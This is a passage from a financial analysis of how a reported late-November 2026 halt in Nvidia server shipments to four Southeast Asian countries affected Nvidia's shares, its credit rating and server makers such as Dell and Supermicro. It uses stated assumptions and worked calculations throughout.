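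Getting licences didn't bring the business back. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the October 2025 quarter, and the large orders it had hoped for never arrived. Politics and stronger Chinese competitors had changed the market by then. An operator in Johor that gets its licence in April 2027 may likewise find that its tenant has gone elsewhere, in which case Nvidia would lose a sale that had looked only delayed in January.

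## Reading the reaction of investors, analysts and rating agencies

Nvidia's shares rose 0.8% on 27 November 2026, the first day of US trading after the Financial Times reported the halt in shipments. The wider market rose twice as much, but the gap was tiny compared with the swings in Nvidia's shares over the previous fortnight. During that fortnight, Nvidia's chief executive resigned and returned, and the shares fell 14% in one session and rose 31% in the next.

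Nvidia's share price probably doesn't show whether investors think the blocked sales are delayed or permanently lost. The difference matters much more to Nvidia's value than the loss in one quarter, because investors value a company on what they expect it to earn over many years. But even a permanent loss of those sales would probably have moved the price by only about 2%, too little to distinguish from the month's other price movements.

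### The share price from 11 November to 1 December

The table lists Nvidia's closing prices alongside the main news. Prices marked "about" are calculated from a reported percentage change. Rows that cover several sessions give the last close and the change over the whole period.

| Date | Close | Change | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | about $173.70 | | First reports of Huang's resignation, after the close |
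| 12 November | $166.19 | −4.3% | Nvidia announces the resignation |
| 13–19 November | $145.98 | −12.2% | Rule becomes public (15–16), results (17), rule takes effect (19) |
| 20 November | $125.53 | −14.0% | SEC accounting inquiry, in the news by the next day |
| 23 November | $165.05 | +31.5% | Huang's return as chief executive |
| 24–25 November | about $149.30 | −9.5% | AI shares fall, S&P puts Nvidia's credit rating on watch (25) |
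| 26 November | US markets closed | | Financial Times reports the halt |
| 27 November | $150.49 | +0.8% | Half-day session |
| 30 November | about $152.55 | +1.4% | Huang due in Congress the next day |
| 1 December | $154.57 | +1.3% | House interview, Kress says "everything is intact" |

The closing prices for 20, 23 and 27 November come from Rowan's *Nvidia Shares Rise 19.88% From Nov. 20 Close Ahead of Senate Hearing* (2026). The 12 November closing price comes from AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026), a machine-written news summary. The other two closing prices come from EconoTimes, in *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* and *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (both 2026).

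This table shows a gain or a loss depending on the dates chosen, and neither measures the effect of the halt. The shares fell 11% from 11 November to 1 December, but they rose 3.5% from 25 November, the last close before the report of the halt.

According to *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026), Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had stepped down as president and chief executive and left the board immediately. The news had reached investors the evening before, and the shares fell about 8% in after-hours trading. They were down more than 14% soon after the market opened on the 12th but ended the day only 4.3% lower. So even for a single piece of news with a clear date, the loss soon after the opening was more than three times the loss at the close.

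The rule's effect on the share price is much harder to isolate. The rule became public on a Sunday, so investors could first react on Monday 16 November. On the Tuesday, Nvidia published its results and its board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The 12.2% fall from 12 to 19 November reflects all of these events, as well as doubts about who would run the company. The shares had also been weak for weeks. They lost 9.2% on 5 November alone, and by 19 November they were nearly 40% below their record close of 6 October.

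Huang's return had the clearest effect. Nvidia's market value rose by more than $950 billion on 23 November. According to Rowan, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, and said it had heard from senior US government officials and was confident that reinstating him posed no risk to national security.

Part of that gain may have come because some in the industry hoped Huang would get the administration to enforce the export-control rule less strictly. If so, the report of the halt three days later was bad news for anyone who had bought for that reason. This is a reason not to treat the leadership and the rule as completely separate.

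AI shares fell again over the next two days, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026) reported the fall on the 24th. On the 25th, CNBC reported the surge of Nvidia chips on the resale market, and Bloomberg reported the stalled data centre loans. The Financial Times learned of the halt from people familiar with the matter, so server makers had presumably begun telling customers by then, and a well-connected trader could have sold before the newspaper published anything.

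That possibility can't be ruled out, but a simpler explanation for the fall is that AI shares in general were retreating. Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) described a second day of declines across these shares after Monday's rally.

### The 13% fall after the results

AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 13% to $127.16 after the results. The shares did fall, but the date of the fall means the results are not the obvious cause.

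Nvidia's shares closed at $145.98 on Thursday 19 November. The 13% fall refers to a price of $127.16 during trading on Friday 20 November, which was 12.9% lower. The shares closed that day at $125.53, down 14.0%. Nvidia had published its results on Tuesday 17 November. Investors normally react to results within minutes, and they had already had two full sessions to do so before Friday's fall.

AiSeek's summary contains two better candidates: an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, into Nvidia's accounting practices, and a statement by Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, that there were no plans to bring Huang back as chief executive. According to the summary, both were public by 21 November, but it doesn't give exact dates.

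Trading in the next session suggests that concern about the leadership caused most of Friday's fall. The shares rose to $165.05 on Huang's return, 13% above their level before the fall. The SEC inquiry was still open, so the shares probably wouldn't have more than recovered if it had caused most of the loss. But the whole market rallied that Monday, and relieved investors may have stopped worrying about the accounts for a day.

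The evidence for the SEC inquiry is thin because it comes from an automatic summary, which can garble its sources. According to the summary, nobody has established whether the inquiry covers Nvidia's switch from billing addresses to headquarters. Nvidia's admission on 4 December that it had material weaknesses in its financial controls makes an inquiry more plausible but does not confirm it.

The 13% fall in the shares was not part of the cost of the halt. It came six days before the halt was reported, and the shares had recovered by then.

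### Separating Nvidia from the market

On 27 November most shares rose, so Nvidia's gain of 0.8% doesn't show that investors welcomed the news. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's move that the market's move doesn't explain:

Abnormal return = share return − (beta × market return)

Beta measures how strongly a share usually responds to the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise or fall 1.5% when the market rises or falls 1%. Analysts estimate beta from past returns, preferably over a long period that ends before the news they are studying. The 1.5 used here for Nvidia is an assumption.

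Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026) reported that Nvidia gained 0.8% on 27 November and that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 1.6%. The calculation is:

0.8% − (1.5 × 1.6%) = −1.6%

Nvidia did 1.6 percentage points worse than a share with that beta normally would on such a day.

On Monday 30 November, the next full session, Nvidia rose 1.37% and the S&P 500 rose 0.65%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Nvidia's abnormal return that day was 1.37% − (1.5 × 0.65%), or about +0.4%. Over the two sessions together, it was −1.2%.

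The next table repeats the calculation with other values of beta and with the Nasdaq Composite, which includes more technology companies. The last column gives the result in dollars, based on Nvidia's market value of about $3.6 trillion at the close on 25 November.

| Market measure | 27 November | 30 November | Both sessions | In market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, beta of 1 | −0.8% | +0.7% | −0.1% | −$3bn |
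| S&P 500, beta of 1.5 | −1.6% | +0.4% | −1.2% | −$43bn |
| S&P 500, beta of 2 | −2.4% | +0.1% | −2.3% | −$84bn |
| Nasdaq, beta of 1 | −1.5% | −0.1% | −1.6% | −$57bn |

All four totals are negative, as one would expect if the halt did some damage. But they range from a loss of $3 billion to a loss of $84 billion, depending on a choice unrelated to Southeast Asia.

Nvidia also makes up enough of both indexes to distort the comparison. Subtracting the market return removes part of Nvidia's own return, which hides a little of any move specific to the company. The distortion is small here because Nvidia's shares moved so little on either day.

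Ordinary noise is a bigger problem. Suppose the standard deviation of Nvidia's daily abnormal return is about 3 percentage points (also an assumption, and probably a low one for November 2026). Statisticians usually want a result about twice that size before they treat it as more than chance, so the shares would have had to do 6 percentage points worse than expected in one day, a loss of about $217 billion. The measured −1.6% is roughly half a standard deviation, and a move of that size can happen on a day with no news.

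### A holiday, a half-day and other news

The timing made the reaction harder to interpret. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) appeared at 06:04 UTC on 26 November, so the news was out by early afternoon in Singapore and before European markets opened. In New York it was 1 a.m. on Thanksgiving, and US markets were closed all day.

Investors in Asia and Europe could therefore trade on the news a day before Americans. Some European exchanges list Nvidia's shares, but most of the trading happens in New York, and a price from a quiet European session can reflect only a few orders. The share prices of Asian suppliers such as TSMC are an even less direct measure, since these companies also sell to Nvidia's competitors. Taipei's stock exchange had also closed for the day when The National published its story.

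The first prices in New York on the 27th are more useful, because by then everybody had seen the news and any European trading. At 9:48 a.m., 18 minutes after the market opened, Nvidia was down 2% at $146.32, according to *英伟达股价迅速走低 下跌2%* (2026), a flash report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The company was then worth $3.53 trillion, about $70 billion less than at Wednesday's close.

This early fall is the best sign that the halt worried investors, though the flash report gives no reason for it. The fall was about the size that a lasting loss of sales would justify, but the shares had recovered by the close. Perhaps buyers decided that Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere, or the rally in the rest of the market lifted the shares.

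US markets opened for only half a day on the 27th, and Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) described trading volumes as thin. In thin trading, one large order can move a price further than usual, and some investors who would have sold on the news were still on holiday. It is therefore sensible to include the Monday. EconoTimes put volume on 1 December at 0.21 times its five-day average, which is so low for a full session that the count may have been incomplete.

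Measuring the reaction over more days, however, brings in more news. On 30 November Nvidia again fell more than 2% before ending higher. The Associated Press's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) linked the swings to Huang's upcoming interviews with three House committees. That same day, Alphabet rose 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies praised its latest AI model. Alphabet's Google trains its models largely on chips it designs itself, so Google's success is not obviously good news for Nvidia.

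By 1 December, Kress's remarks at the UBS conference were also affecting the share price. Nvidia's general counsel was due before House investigators on the 2nd, Huang testified to the Senate on the 3rd, and the company gave notice on the 4th that its quarterly report would be late. An abnormal return measured over the whole week would mostly reflect those events.

Nvidia might also have lagged on the 27th because it had already rebounded. It closed 19.9% above its price of a week earlier, while the S&P 500 was up 5.6% over the same period. The rally that day favoured AI shares that had fallen hard in November, which gave investors looking for bargains cheaper options.

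The gap between Nvidia's share performance and another chip company's can be a misleading measure of what the halt cost. Broadcom, which designs AI and networking chips, rose 3.8% on each of the two days. Nvidia did 5.4 percentage points worse over the two sessions, a gap equal to about $195 billion of its market value. That is far more than the four countries could plausibly be worth to Nvidia, so most of the gap must have another cause. One is that Broadcom helps design Google's chips and probably gained from the same news that lifted Alphabet.

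### What a percentage fall means in money

At a market value of $3.6 trillion, a 1% move in Nvidia's share price is worth $36 billion, about 27 times the $1.3 billion of revenue at risk this quarter under the central estimate. The share price reflects the profits investors expect in all future years, whereas the estimate covers one quarter. A headline such as "Nvidia loses $36 billion on export fears" therefore does not show that investors expect $36 billion of lost sales or that they have panicked.

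Projected earnings can be used to convert a lasting loss of yearly profit into a loss of market value. According to CNBC figures relayed by AiSeek, Nvidia traded at about 9.3 times its projected yearly earnings when it was worth $3.2 trillion, which implies projected earnings of about $344 billion. If the forecasts were the same when Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion, investors were paying about 10.5 times projected earnings. At that multiple, each $1 billion of yearly profit that investors think Nvidia has lost for good should reduce its market value by roughly $10.5 billion.

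The table uses that ratio to show how much revenue Nvidia would have to lose every year to justify a given fall. It assumes that 60 cents of each lost dollar of sales would have been after-tax profit, in line with the margins Nvidia expects.

| Fall in the shares | Lost market value | Multiple of the $1.3bn at risk this quarter | Lasting loss of revenue that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $36bn | 27 | about $6bn a year |
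| 2% | $72bn | 54 | about $11bn a year |
| 5% | $181bn | 136 | about $29bn a year |
| 10% | $361bn | 271 | about $57bn a year |

If the halt cost Nvidia only this quarter's $1.3 billion of sales, the company would lose about three cents of profit a share, or 0.02% of the share price. Nvidia's shares can move that much between two trades, so no method could detect the loss in the market data.

The central estimate was that a full year under the rule would cost Nvidia about $11 billion of revenue in fiscal 2028. If investors expected Nvidia to lose that amount every year, the shares should fall by about 2%, or nearly $3 each. A fall of that size would still be well within the noise in November 2026's share price, though a careful study might detect it in a calmer month.

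A 5% fall in the share price would be hard to explain by the four countries alone, because it corresponds to about $29 billion of lost revenue a year. On the central assumptions, Nvidia would lose about $22 billion in fiscal 2028 if it lost every order from the region that needs a licence and found no other buyers for the chips. Investors who marked the shares down by 5% would have to be worried about something larger, such as the rule being extended to more countries, which its terms allow.

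These conversions are rough because the price-to-earnings ratio moved sharply in November, and a lower ratio makes the same lost profit worth less. The $344 billion is also an analyst forecast from before the halt.

### Comments from analysts and fund managers

Four market reports, by Reuters and the Associated Press on the 27th and by the Associated Press and Xinhua on the 30th, attributed the day's trading to bargain-hunting, interest rates, the cost of AI and Huang's troubles in Washington. None mentioned the halt. The omission suggests that traders weren't talking about the halt, but it doesn't show that investors ignored the news, because reporters write such explanations quickly and after the fact.

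The two investors Reuters quoted on 27 November were discussing the market as a whole. Jamie Cox, managing partner at Harris Financial Group, said it was so oversold "that a bounce was inevitable". Andrew Slimmon, a senior portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley Investment Management, said short-term investors had pulled so much money out of technology shares that the rally could continue the next week as they bought back in. If Slimmon was right, much of the buying that day had little to do with any company's prospects, which makes the day's market return a poor benchmark for Nvidia.

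Fundstrat, a research firm, published a note on Nvidia that day. Rowan reports that Fundstrat named $156 and $171 as price levels to watch and treated $163 to $165 as an important range for the close. This was technical analysis, which looks for patterns in past prices. CoinGape, a site that mainly covers cryptocurrencies, used a similar analysis and expected the shares to meet resistance around $169. These levels aren't price targets or judgments about servers in Malaysia.

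One argument for a small effect is that chips are scarce. JPMorgan's low estimate of cloud companies' chip inventories implies that Nvidia could sell most of the blocked chips to other customers, and Kress's statement on 1 December supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's low share price also suggests a small effect. The shares were trading at 9.3 times projected earnings, against about 29 for AMD, its main rival in AI chips. Investors who pay so little for each dollar of forecast profit already seem to expect that some of it won't arrive, so losing a few billion dollars of sales in Southeast Asia would hardly surprise them.

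The held servers alone are not enough reason to expect a large effect. Reuters attributed part of November's losses to fears of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. An investor with that fear would see the halt as an early sign of what stricter controls would do, and would worry less about the orders in Johor than about the countries where shipments might be halted next. The surplus computing capacity in Asia that Ronit Jain described could add to the loss by replacing some chip sales in the United States.

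The argument for a small effect seems stronger for the quarter ending in January, because the waiting lists were long and well documented. The argument for a large effect is about several years of policy, so nobody could have tested it by early December.

Brokers' notes on Nvidia published before 26 November came too early to reflect the reported halt, though forecast cuts on the 16th or 17th could reflect the rule. Once the date is clear, the size and shape of a forecast change help to show what the analyst had in mind.

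If analysts are reacting to the halt itself, they should cut their revenue forecasts for the January quarter, perhaps by about a billion dollars, and add some of that revenue to their forecasts for later in 2027. If they are reacting to the rule, they should lower their forecasts for fiscal 2028 and beyond. If they are worried about the leadership, they might leave their sales forecasts unchanged and value the stock at a lower price-to-earnings multiple.

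A change in the price-to-earnings ratio has by far the largest effect on a price target. With projected earnings of about $14 a share, lowering the ratio from 10.5 to 9.5 cuts the target by $14, while losing $11 billion of revenue a year cuts it by less than $3. So if an analyst cut a target by $20 after the report of the halt, most of the cut almost certainly reflected something other than the lost revenue, even if the note's headline was about the halt.

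### Nvidia's credit rating

On 25 November S&P Global Ratings put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a downgrade. The rating is S&P's opinion of how likely Nvidia is to repay its debts, and it stood at AA, the third-highest grade. *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch Over Governance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that S&P could lower the rating within 90 days, by about 23 February 2027, and that any cut would most likely be one grade, to AA−.

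S&P's stated reasons concerned Nvidia's governance. The agency said that Huang's departure and return did not "sufficiently answer our questions" about how the board oversees executives' conduct. It said the long tenure of some directors might have compromised their independence, and that Nvidia's governance might not have kept up with its growth. It also pointed to "key man" risk, the danger of depending too heavily on one person. That dependence had just been unusually visible in the share price.

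The decision came a day before the reported halt, so it can't have been a response to it. It could have reflected the November rule, which had been public for ten days. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s AA Credit Rating Faces 90-Day Review Over Governance Risks* (2026), published on 8 December, says that the review also covers the possible effects of export controls and Nvidia's policy on "extending its balance sheet", which presumably means using its own finances to support customers.

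The outcome of the review could therefore connect the halt to the credit watch. *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA, says S&P expected to limit any downgrade to one grade only if no investigation or new disclosure damaged Nvidia's reputation or business prospects. A finding that Nvidia had knowingly let chips reach barred buyers through Southeast Asia would do such damage, but a few weeks of late deliveries to Malaysia would not.

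APA reported that Nvidia's shares were down more than 7% during trading on the 25th, putting the company on course to lose over $250 billion of market value. The S&P 500 also fell as much as 3.2% that day before recovering almost all of it by the close, so Nvidia's fall should not be attributed entirely to the agency.

A one-notch downgrade would cost Nvidia little directly, because at AA− it would still be among the safest borrowers in the world. It would matter slightly more to Nvidia's customers, because a lender that accepts Nvidia's guarantee for a young cloud company is relying on Nvidia's credit. A bank already waiting for an operator in Indonesia to get a US export licence would have one more reason to hold back if the guarantor were weaker.

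## What held shipments do to Dell, Supermicro and the Asian server makers

A held server costs its maker more than it costs Nvidia, relative to each company's profit on the sale. The maker has paid for the chips, or soon must, and it usually can't invoice its customer until the machine ships. Of the two server makers named in reports of the stop, Supermicro is less able to withstand a long delay. Its operations used $434 million of cash in its latest quarter, while Dell's generated $4.5 billion. Neither company's headline results show its sales in the four countries, so the calculations below show how a given loss would affect each company, not what either has lost.

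### Who pays while the servers wait

The invented Johor order shows how the cost shifts to the server maker. Suppose Nvidia delivers $30 million of parts on 2 November, with payment due in 30 days. The maker finishes the servers on 27 November, and its customer pays $40 million 45 days after delivery.

If the servers ship at once, the maker pays Nvidia $30 million on 2 December and collects from its customer on 11 January, so it has to finance the parts for 40 days. If the servers wait 90 days first, the customer pays on 11 April and the maker has to finance the parts for 130 days. Nvidia gets its money on 2 December in both cases.

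The maker also has a much lower margin than Nvidia. If its gross margin is 7%, it keeps $2.8 million of the $40 million after the direct cost of the machines. At the 71.5% gross margin Nvidia expects this quarter, Nvidia keeps about $21.5 million of its $30 million. Nvidia would therefore lose more if the order disappeared before it sold the chips. Once the servers are built, though, the maker has $37.2 million tied up in them to earn a gross profit of $2.8 million.

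A deposit from the customer or longer credit from Nvidia would reduce that burden. Large buyers sometimes pay for parts in advance, but a young cloud company whose bank has just frozen its loan is less likely to have done so.

### A $350 million batch

Suppose a server maker has $350 million of finished servers that it can't ship for 90 days, and it borrows at 6% a year. The interest is:

$350 million × 6% × 90/365 = about $5.2 million

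At a 7% margin, the gross profit on the batch is $24.5 million, so the interest takes about a fifth of it. This slightly overstates the interest cost, because the maker has spent $325.5 million on the servers, not their full selling price. At that rate, the maker could hold the servers for about 14 months before interest used up the gross profit.

A price cut does the same damage immediately. If the original buyer drops out and the maker has to sell the servers to someone else for 7% less, it loses the $24.5 million. Rents for Nvidia's B300 chips fell by about 7% in November, though server prices don't necessarily follow rents, especially while buyers are waiting months for new machines.

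The size of the batch is realistic. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Singapore had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines, in deals worth around $390 million.

To test the assumed 7% margin, the table applies three of Supermicro's quarterly gross margins to the same $350 million batch. The company's gross margin was 12.7% in the quarter ended 30 September 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026), a machine-written summary of its filing. It was 17.5% in the previous quarter and 9.3% a year earlier.

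| Gross margin | Gross profit on the batch | Part taken by 90 days' interest | Price cut that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (assumed) | $24.5m | 21% | 7% |
| 9.3% (Supermicro, September 2025 quarter) | $32.6m | 16% | 9.3% |
| 12.7% (Supermicro, September 2026 quarter) | $44.5m | 12% | 12.7% |
| 17.5% (Supermicro, June 2026 quarter) | $61.3m | 8% | 17.5% |

These are averages for everything Supermicro sells, and its biggest AI orders may well have lower margins. Between the June and September quarters, its sales rose from $11.1 billion to $19.9 billion, while gross profit rose only from about $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion. Each extra dollar of sales brought in roughly seven cents of gross profit. This suggests 7% is a reasonable figure for a large AI deal, though it isn't a true margin for the new orders because prices and costs changed on the older business too.

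Dell's average gross margin is higher, at 21%. In the quarter ended 30 October, it made a gross profit of about $11.6 billion (operating income plus operating expenses) on revenue of $54.9 billion. Those figures include storage and ordinary servers, though. Dell's finance chief, David Kennedy, said profitability had risen "even as AI servers become a larger part of our business", which implies that AI servers are less profitable than the rest.

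The interest rate matters much less than the margin. At 12% a year instead of 6%, interest over the 90 days would be $10.4 million, still less than half the gross profit at the lowest margin in the table. A maker that is confident of a licence in March can afford to wait for it. Its main risk is that the licence never comes and it has to resell the servers in a weaker market.

### How server makers responded

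Of the server makers Nikkei Asia interviewed, one had halted all shipments to the region and was taking no new customers. Another had stopped shipping on legal advice, although it considered its servers compliant. A third was still shipping and planned to seek licences.

The last of these answers is hard to reconcile with a total stop. Nvidia's instruction may not have reached every maker, or it may have allowed some deliveries. The maker may also have relied on the exemption for American buyers or the allowance for goods in transit. Outside those exceptions, a maker that ships advanced chips before applying for a licence is breaking the rule.

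The maker that stopped on its lawyers' advice had good reason to be careful. A founder of Supermicro is awaiting trial over servers that prosecutors say went to China through Southeast Asia. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) says the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation, to its Entity List on 25 November, the day before news of the stop. Suppliers may now need a licence even to send Megaspeed spare parts. Inquisitr, which produces its stories with AI tools, said nobody knew whether the listing and the stop were connected.

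A few months' interest costs little compared with the possible penalties. If the $350 million batch waits 90 days and then ships, the maker has paid $5.2 million in interest to avoid any chance of losing its access to American technology. This helps explain why some makers stopped more shipments than the rule required.

Makers also told Nikkei Asia that they feared being left with unsold boards, the modules that carry Nvidia's chips. A maker has to order the boards before it builds the servers, and in the Johor example they account for three-quarters of the servers' selling price. An unused board is easier to move to another order than a finished server, because the maker can still build it into whatever the next customer wants. But Nvidia brings out new chips about once a year, so a board stored for too long becomes outdated.

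Nvidia's approvals had also slowed. If the slowdown applies to orders outside the four countries, the halt could delay sales that need no licence, and an estimate based only on Southeast Asian orders would leave out the cost of those delays.

Some makers were turning to Japan and South Korea, where the new destination control doesn't apply. This works for a Japanese cloud company with Japanese tenants, but not for an operator that planned to rent a large cluster in Johor to a Chinese company and now wants to do so near Seoul, because the control on tenants applies worldwide. Even a willing buyer in Japan may have no site ready before spring.

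### Dell

Dell published its results on 24 November, five days after the rule took effect and two days before the Financial Times reported the stop. Revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $54.9 billion, and sales of AI servers rose 291% to $22.0 billion, according to Hartware's *Dell Technologies Delivers Third Quarter Fiscal 2027 Financial Results* (2026), an extract from the company's press release. Dell's server and storage division earned 91% of the operating profit of its business segments, up from 70% a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *戴尔第三财季营收549亿美元增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元、订单积压1323亿* (2026). A problem with servers therefore now affects most of Dell's profit.

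Dell also had a $132.3 billion backlog of undelivered AI orders, six times its AI server sales for the quarter. Prior (2026), in *Dell's (NYSE: DELL) Record $132 Billion AI Backlog*, argued that because of this backlog, a regional delay pushes revenue into later quarters instead of eliminating it.

This is true of orders that Dell can eventually ship. Dell has six quarters of work waiting, so it can also use its next boards for a customer in Texas while one in Johor waits for a licence. But the backlog figure dates from 30 October, before the rule existed, and may include orders that will never get a licence. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, said the company had "rigorously vetted" each new order for the quality of the customer and its access to money, land and power. A buyer in Malaysia could pass those checks and still not be allowed to receive the servers.

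A finished machine is harder to reassign to another customer than a place in the queue. Clarke said Dell tests each complete rack before shipping it and has it running within six hours of delivery. Because Dell builds and tests the whole rack first, it has already spent nearly all of the rack's cost by the time it finds that it can't ship it to Malaysia.

Dell can hold a lot of such racks in inventory. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026) puts its inventories at $29.4 billion at the end of October, up from $10.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue doubled over the same period, and at the quarter's rate of sales the inventories would last about 62 days. The stop came four weeks later, so it can't have caused any of the increase. A held batch worth $350 million would add only about 1% to inventories, so the cost probably won't be visible on Dell's next balance sheet unless the held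 orders run to billions of dollars.

Cash isn't an immediate worry either. Dell's operations generated $4.46 billion in the quarter, according to CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026). Dell had $31.2 billion of long-term debt, and its total liabilities of $145.7 billion were slightly more than its assets. A profitable company can end up in that position by returning money to shareholders, and Dell spent $4.9 billion on dividends and share buybacks that quarter. It could slow the buybacks if it needed money for held servers.

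Dell raised its revenue forecast for the full fiscal year from $192 billion to $202 billion, including an increase in AI server revenue from $74 billion to $78 billion. It expects $56.3 billion of revenue in the quarter ending 29 January 2027. The rule had already taken effect, so Dell's managers must have known about it, but they may not have known that Nvidia would stop shipments. Neither Clarke nor Kennedy mentioned export controls in the press release.

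Dell's higher forecast is only modest evidence that it expected little harm. Much of the increase came from the quarter that had just ended, when revenue beat analysts' forecasts by $5.7 billion. Dell could also have lost an order in Malaysia and still raised its forecast if sales grew enough elsewhere.

Dell should be able to resell most standard held servers without a deep discount if demand keeps exceeding supply. On the earnings call, Clarke said that demand was pulling further ahead of supply and that the imbalance would be worse in 2027 than in 2026, according to *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元* (杨, 2026). Executives often describe their products as scarce, but Dell took $60.2 billion of new AI orders in one quarter and delivered $22.0 billion, which supports what he said.

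By the evening of 27 November, Dell, Supermicro and Nvidia had issued no public statements since the Financial Times report, Prior wrote. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said only that the government was "engaging our businesses".

### Supermicro

Supermicro is growing faster than Dell and has less money in reserve. Its sales in the September quarter were $19.9 billion, four times those of a year earlier. Its net income was $1.594 billion, or $1.75 a share, according to Secwatch.observer's summary and a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, *Super Micro Computer Inc. Bottom Line Climbs In Q1* (2026).

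Supermicro's operations consumed $434 million despite its profit, mostly because it was growing. A maker that nearly doubles its sales in three months has to buy the parts for new orders before customers pay for them. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Supermicro's record AI server sales put margins and cash conversion in focus* that it was unclear from the results how much of the growth would become lasting profit and cash.

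At the end of September, Supermicro had $6.9 billion of cash against $8.6 billion of bank debt and convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. A held batch of $350 million would tie up about $306 million at the company's average margin, which Supermicro could manage. If $2 billion of servers were stuck for 90 days, they would tie up about $1.75 billion, or a quarter of its cash. Interest at 6% would add only $26 million, compared with a quarterly profit of $1.6 billion. The delay would hurt Supermicro mainly by leaving it less cash to buy parts for other customers.

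The halt came as Supermicro was trying to fix this weakness. In early November, its managers told analysts that orders were moving through faster and that cash flow would improve (Hess, 2026, *Supermicro eyes faster cash conversion as turnaround times shrink to 74 days*). A 90-day hold on one order in fifty would add less than two days to the 74-day average, so only a large amount of held business would undo the improvement.

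Supermicro gave its forecast on 3 November, before the rule, so the forecast can't have allowed for the rule's effects. The company expected sales of $19.5 billion to $21.5 billion in the December quarter and $72 billion to $82 billion for the fiscal year to June 2027. At the middle of both ranges, sales in the second half of the fiscal year would average $18.3 billion a quarter, less than Supermicro had just achieved. Hess attributed the caution to component shortages. The cautious forecast leaves some room for lost orders in Southeast Asia, and because components are short, Supermicro can use the memory and other parts from servers it can't deliver elsewhere.

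### The same loss at both companies

Reports of the stop don't include the number of orders either company is holding. To compare the two, suppose 3% of each company's AI server sales were going to buyers in the four countries who now need a licence. This is the same share as in the central case for Nvidia (5% of sales, three-fifths of them not exempt). Suppose also that all of those deliveries stopped on 26 November and that neither company resold the machines before its quarter ended.

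| | Dell | Supermicro |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ends | 29 January 2027 | 31 December 2026 |
| Days affected | 65 of 91 | 36 of 92 |
| Quarterly sales used | $22.0bn (AI servers, October quarter) | $20.5bn (middle of guidance) |
| Sales missed | $0.47bn | $0.24bn |
| Part of guided revenue | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Supermicro's loss is proportionally larger than Dell's, even though its quarter ends a month earlier, because Dell also sells PCs, storage and ordinary servers. The calculation somewhat overstates Supermicro's loss by treating all of its sales as AI servers.

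Neither result is large. The stop alone would take Supermicro's sales from the middle of its guidance to the bottom, a drop of $1 billion, only if about 12.5% of those sales were going to buyers in the region who need licences. That is possible for a company with a few very large customers. A single order due in December for a new data centre could be worth more than the whole $0.24 billion.

These losses appear in the server maker's accounts before Nvidia's, because Nvidia has normally booked its sale by the time a server is finished. A licence granted in March would come too late for either company's current quarter.

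### Share prices on 27 November

On the first day of US trading after the report, Dell's shares rose 6.7% to $316.96, while Supermicro's rose only 1.9% to $23.76. The table compares them with Nvidia and with Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a rival server maker that did not appear in reports of the halt. The prices are from Prior. The middle column subtracts 1.5 times the S&P 500's 1.6% gain, as earlier for Nvidia, and the last column subtracts the 4.69% rise in the PHLX Semiconductor index of chip companies.

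| Share | Change on 27 November | Compared with S&P 500, beta of 1.5 | Compared with chip companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | +6.70% | +4.30% | +2.01% |
| HPE | +4.75% | +2.35% | +0.06% |
| Supermicro | +1.93% | −0.47% | −2.76% |
| Nvidia | +0.80% | −1.60% | −3.89% |

Prior credited Dell's backlog for the gain. That is doubtful, because investors had known about the backlog since Tuesday evening. The shares traded at around $307 after the results came out, according to *Dell's $132 Billion Queue Turns Orders Into Steel*, an article on the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion. But on Wednesday, the first full session afterwards, they closed at $297.06, only 0.6% higher than before the results. Investors may have needed a calmer day to respond to the results, since the whole market fell sharply during Wednesday's session before recovering. Or Dell may have risen with other technology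 shares in Friday's rebound.

Dell's shares rose 20% on 23 November, when Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia, and fell 12% the next day, before the results. After swings that large, a 6.7% gain in a half-day session is weak evidence about Malaysia, though it does suggest that investors didn't see the stop as a serious threat to Dell.

Supermicro's shares did 2.8 percentage points worse than HPE's, a gap equal to about $430 million of Supermicro's market value. The gap is consistent with investors expecting the halt to hurt Supermicro most. But it is also well within the normal range for a volatile share, and Supermicro had other troubles, including the case against its founder.

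Most of the fall in Dell's and Supermicro's shares came before anyone reported the halt in shipments. Supermicro's shares lost 27.9% in November, and Dell's were 25.3% below their 30 October close even after Friday's gain. At $23.76, Supermicro's shares were priced at about 3.4 times the latest quarter's annualized earnings. Investors evidently doubted that those earnings would last, and did so before the halt was reported.

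### The Taiwanese manufacturers
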